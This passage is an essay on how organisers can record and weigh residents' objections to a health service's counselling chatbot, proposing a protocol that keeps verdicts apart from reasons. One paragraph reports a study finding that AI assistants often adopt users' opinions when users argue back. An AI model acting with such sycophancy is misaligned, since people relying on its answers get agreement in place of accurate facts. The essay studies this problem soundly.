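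Counting only objections whose reasons survive an answer keeps out plain mistakes, but it favours articulate people, and it favours the organisers if they write the answers. It also teaches people which reasons to give. American rules on school vaccination suggest how this last effect might work. Most states let parents refuse vaccines on religious grounds, and some also accept personal beliefs. Vermont stopped accepting personal beliefs in 2016, and the share of kindergartners with a religious exemption rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, according to *Religious Vaccine Exemptions in Kindergartners* (2019). Public Health Post's *Blotchy Excuses* describes a similar change in Washington State, where personal-belief exemptions fell from 3.7% to 2.0% of students after new exemption rules, while religious ones rose from 0.3% to 1.4%.

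Vermont's parents probably did not become more religious that year, but the figures don't prove that they lied. A parent with both religious and nonreligious objections needed to give only one, and may have chosen the easier option until the state removed it. The data are statewide totals, so they don't show how many families switched. Joshua Williams, who led the Vermont study, said in Healio's *Religious vaccine exemptions increasing in US* (2019) that the change reduced total nonmedical exemptions, but that such a policy might obscure parents' reasons. A consultation that accepts only some reasons could likewise receive fewer objections and have a less accurate record of why people object.

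Interviewers could instead keep asking until a person reaches a value that no longer changes, which is roughly how moral graph elicitation works. That may get past a weak first reason, but it takes much more time, and somebody has to decide when an answer is stable. An interviewer who hopes to find a deep value will stop on reaching one, while one who suspects rationalisation may go on until the person gives up. This approach also favours people who like to talk about their values. A resident who objects because the last computer system lost his records has a sufficient reason but no deeper value to offer.

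The remaining policy is to treat the objection as a sacred value, stop arguing and look for an accommodation. The health service could let callers ask for a human, or reserve some calls, such as those from suicidal people, for counsellors. This favours people with firm convictions and leaves others somewhat worse off. Suppose 60 people call in a night and the one counsellor on duty can take 12 calls. If 20% of callers ask for her, she can speak to all of them. If half do, 18 must wait or settle for the chatbot. An opt-out also meets only part of the participant's objection, because she thinks nobody in distress should get a chatbot.

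The organisers would also have to decide whether people must prove they qualify for an accommodation. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* (Correira, Kamstra and colleagues, 2024) found no switch to medical exemptions at 3,632 schools outside New York City after New York repealed its nonmedical vaccine exemptions in 2019. When California made a similar change, a rise in medical exemptions partly offset the gain in vaccination. Correira and colleagues suggest that paperwork explains the difference, since New York introduced a strict procedure for documenting medical exemptions, while California's law widened the permitted grounds to include family medical history.

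Requiring strict proof can therefore stop people from switching to another reason, at least when somebody can check the proof. A doctor can certify an allergy, but nobody can certify that a caller deserves to speak to a human being. If the health service demanded proof of a sacred value like this, it would mostly reward people who sound convincing.

### A protocol that keeps verdicts and reasons apart

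Researchers have tried several parts of the protocol proposed below, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Its opening steps resemble the survey by Mun and colleagues.

1. Before anyone replies to them, participants privately record their verdict, its strength from 0 to 100 and all their reasons. The form includes the verdict that nobody should use AI for this purpose, and it states that moral reasons are as welcome as practical ones.
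2. Participants say what would change their verdict. An objector says whether she would object if each reason were the only thing wrong, whether she would object if nothing on her list were wrong, and whether she can think of any case in which she would accept the system.
3. Someone whom the organiser neither chose nor can dismiss answers the factual claims and leaves the other reasons alone. Participants say whether they believe each answer.
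4. Participants give their verdict, its strength and their reasons again, in response to the same questions. The organisers log which reasons each person kept, dropped or added. Adding one carries no penalty.
5. The organisers write a few sentences on what they think each participant values and wants done. The participant corrects this statement until she approves it. Her verdict stays attached to it, so that nobody can record the value and lose the refusal.
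6. Supporters go through every step too, and hear answers of the same quality.

Every verdict from the second round counts equally, whatever the log shows. The system's designers use the log to decide what to fix.

An AI system could answer the factual claims cheaply, but it might give in when a participant argues back. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 AI assistants for sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's opinion. The median rate was 50% when users asked direct questions and 79% when they argued. The topics included values as well as scientific consensus, so the rate for plain facts may differ. Even so, a person should check the answers and be available to defend them.

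The fifth step matters because summaries can lose minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions, tested 18 language models on summarising them, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent these views. A participant who sees only the group's summary cannot easily tell whether her objection is missing because few people shared it or because the model left it out, but she can look for her own statement if she has approved one.

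### The counselling case under two outcomes

The counselling participant could go through this protocol in quite different ways. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Human presence is on her first list | Human presence comes up later |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before any reply | Privacy, bad advice, human presence | Privacy, bad advice |
| Strength before any reply | 90 | 90 |
| Would she object if nothing on her list were wrong? | No | Yes |
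| Does she believe the answers about privacy and advice? | Yes | Yes |
| Strength after the answers | 60 | 88 |
| Reasons after the answers | Human presence | Human presence |

If human presence was on her first list, the fall from 90 to 60 suggests that her practical worries mattered and that the answers helped. The organisers write that she wants people in distress to be able to reach a human. She corrects this to say that callers should not have to talk to a chatbot first. She adds that she could accept one that answered only when every counsellor was busy, if a counsellor rang back within the hour. She still votes against the original plan, but the health service now has an alternative to cost and put to the panel.

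If human presence comes up only later, her objection apparently depended little on her practical reasons. She believes both answers, yet her objection has hardly weakened, and she had already said that she would object even if nothing on her list were wrong. She may have been rationalising a dislike, or she may have needed the discussion to find words for what she valued. The organisers do not have to decide which. They stop treating better encryption as a way to satisfy her, ask her to approve a statement of her new reason, and let the panel debate that reason on its merits. If she also rejects the chatbot as a backup, no redesign will win her over, and the organisers count her vote as one vote against.

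A supporter's log might look similar. Suppose he wants the chatbot because callers wait too long, and he rates his support at 85. He then learns that two more counsellors would shorten the waits just as much for the same money. He believes this, but he still rates his support at 84 and now says that young people prefer typing to talking. If the organisers call the objector irrational, they have to call him irrational too.

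### What makes people accept a decision they opposed?

If the panel approves the chatbot, the health service still needs the participant to see the decision as legitimate. Political scientists call this losers' consent. Fulay and colleagues studied it in their experiment with 181 Americans, all of whom saw decisions go against them. The three proposals, all about work, were a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants.

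The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to a 45-minute voice interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. They also randomly assigned about half to use the display of other people's recorded experiences, which also placed each person on a scale from opposition to support. Some participants had both, some had one and some had neither.

The display had the larger effect on trust. Among people who had no interview, those who used the display scored 0.71 standard deviations higher on trust in the decision and 0.77 higher on feeling that they understood it. Their willingness to abide by it was 0.34 higher, though that result is less certain. Their support for the policies did not measurably change, so organisers should not treat acceptance of a decision as a sign that they have answered an objection.

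The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but did not significantly increase their trust in the decision. It also seems to have weakened the display's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The protocol could cause the same reaction, because it asks people to explain themselves at length and may then overrule them.

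In follow-up conversations, some participants wanted to know why a decision had passed, and one complained that majority support is "not a reason". The health service could publish its reasons beside the objectors' approved statements and say what it changed because of those statements. It could also make a symbolic concession like those that calmed some absolutists.

The experiment makes losing look easier than it is. The decisions were simulated, did not affect anyone's job, and did not concern AI. The researchers also chose which people appeared in the display so that the crowd's apparent opinion matched the result, and a health service that did this would deserve to lose the residents' trust.

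### Participants may give whatever reasons they expect to count

Some participants will choose their reasons strategically, but they gain less by it under the protocol. A false privacy worry might lead the designers to waste money on encryption, but it would not make anyone's vote count for more. Strength ratings are easier to abuse. If organisers gave more weight to stronger objections, anyone who wanted to win would answer 100. Organisers should therefore use the ratings only to compare each participant's answers with her own earlier ones.

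The drawback is that a resident who has called the service in despair then counts no more than one who is mildly curious about it. Developers face a similar trade-off when they train AI models on people's ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing methods give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, and that a single strategic rater can damage the result almost without limit. It also proves that, without further assumptions, any method that removes this incentive will fall short of the best possible result.

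Exemptions give people a stronger motive to exaggerate, since a parent who claims a qualifying belief gets one. The health service can avoid this by letting any caller ask for a human without giving a reason. More people will probably use the option than if they had to justify it, but nobody will have to invent a sacred value to get it.

### Repeated questioning may wear people down

Persistent questioning can produce agreement that has little to do with the arguments. Marshall used polls to estimate how often people would abandon an answer under different conditions. His estimate was 60% for someone who supported a proposal on an unfamiliar subject and heard a fourth counterargument late in an online survey. It was 21% for someone who opposed a proposal about a military conflict and heard a first counterargument after an early question in a poll that was not online. The three extra counterarguments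 account for about 12 points of the gap. Some of that may be real persuasion, but an organiser who kept presenting counterarguments could get people to agree just by tiring them out.

Asking twice could also have the opposite effect. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* sets out the hypothesis that people who have stated an opinion feel pressure to stay consistent, which makes later arguments look weaker than they are. If so, the protocol's private first record might make both objectors and supporters seem more stubborn. A large exercise can test for this by having a random group hear the same answers but give their verdicts only at the end. The best protection for participants is the protocol's limit of one round of answers, in which anyone may say "I have nothing to add" without their view counting for less.

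Organisers may want AI to do the interviewing because it costs less, but an AI interviewer can press too little or too much. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, coded all 428 turns an AI interviewer took in interviews with 15 students. Only 4.9% of the turns asked for more detail about something the student had said. More than a quarter of the turns with questions had several, although the researchers had told the system to ask one at a time, and students often answered only the first. An interviewer like this would miss many of the reasons the protocol needs. Wuttke and colleagues tested a newer model that asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to the older one. Human interviewers quoted in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) worried that AI-generated questions could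 become aggressive and cross an interviewee's boundaries, though a few thought AI might make fewer mistakes than people.

People may speak more freely to a machine. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study felt less social pressure, but elaborated less. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites evidence that people disclose more to more conversational chatbots, but are also slightly more likely to give answers that make them look good. A plain written form may therefore be the best way to collect the first list of reasons.

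Better models may fix the questioning, but people who object to AI may still not take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,850 Germans were told about discussions where either AI or people carried out tasks such as summarising opinions. People were less interested in taking part when AI did the work, especially if they thought AI was risky. Those who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance. This suggests that an AI interviewer would lose the strongest objectors. Zhang and colleagues also found that trust depended on what the choice of an AI interviewer implied about the organiser. A participant who thinks that distressed people deserve a human being might trust the health service less if it used an AI to interview her about that view.

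### The organiser gains when objections look irrational

A company that wants to sell a chatbot, or a health service that wants to install one, benefits if its critics seem confused, because it can then go ahead without answering them. The protocol's log of changed reasons could even help it do this, by letting a press officer announce that most objectors had been inconsistent. The organiser should therefore never publish figures on objectors without the same figures on supporters, and someone other than the organiser should hold the log.

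This conflict of interest can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Pandey and Saxena think official records filter out refusals whatever the officials intend. Others suspect more deliberate behaviour. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes "participation washing", the critics' term for exercises that benefit designers and manufacture consent for decisions nobody made democratically. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that organisations can adopt the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda.

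An independent fact-checker solves only part of this problem, because the organiser may still choose the question and ignore the result. Pandey and Saxena point to UTOPIA, an early Scandinavian project in which workers helped to design the technology they would use. The workers had influence because a trade union with its own authority backed them. Legal powers can help too, but institutions may find ways around them. Oakland, California, passed one of the strongest American laws on public control of police surveillance technology, but the law's own campaigners immediately recognised its exception for "exigent circumstances" as a loophole.

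For the counselling chatbot, a patients' organisation or an elected council could appoint the person who answers factual claims, keep the log and publish the results. Bachmann and colleagues add that the public should help decide how much weight each group's preferences get, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Otherwise an organiser can use technical arguments to override what people say they want. The overseer also needs to start before the health service buys anything, since a panel that meets afterwards can do little more than adjust the settings.

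Consulting people without intending to respond is itself harmful. Pandey and Saxena argue that repeated silence from an institution wears away people's sense that they can address it at all. They quote Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against facial recognition in Detroit and described herself as "beyond exhausted". If the health service has already signed the contract, it should tell the residents so and ask them only about what it can still change.
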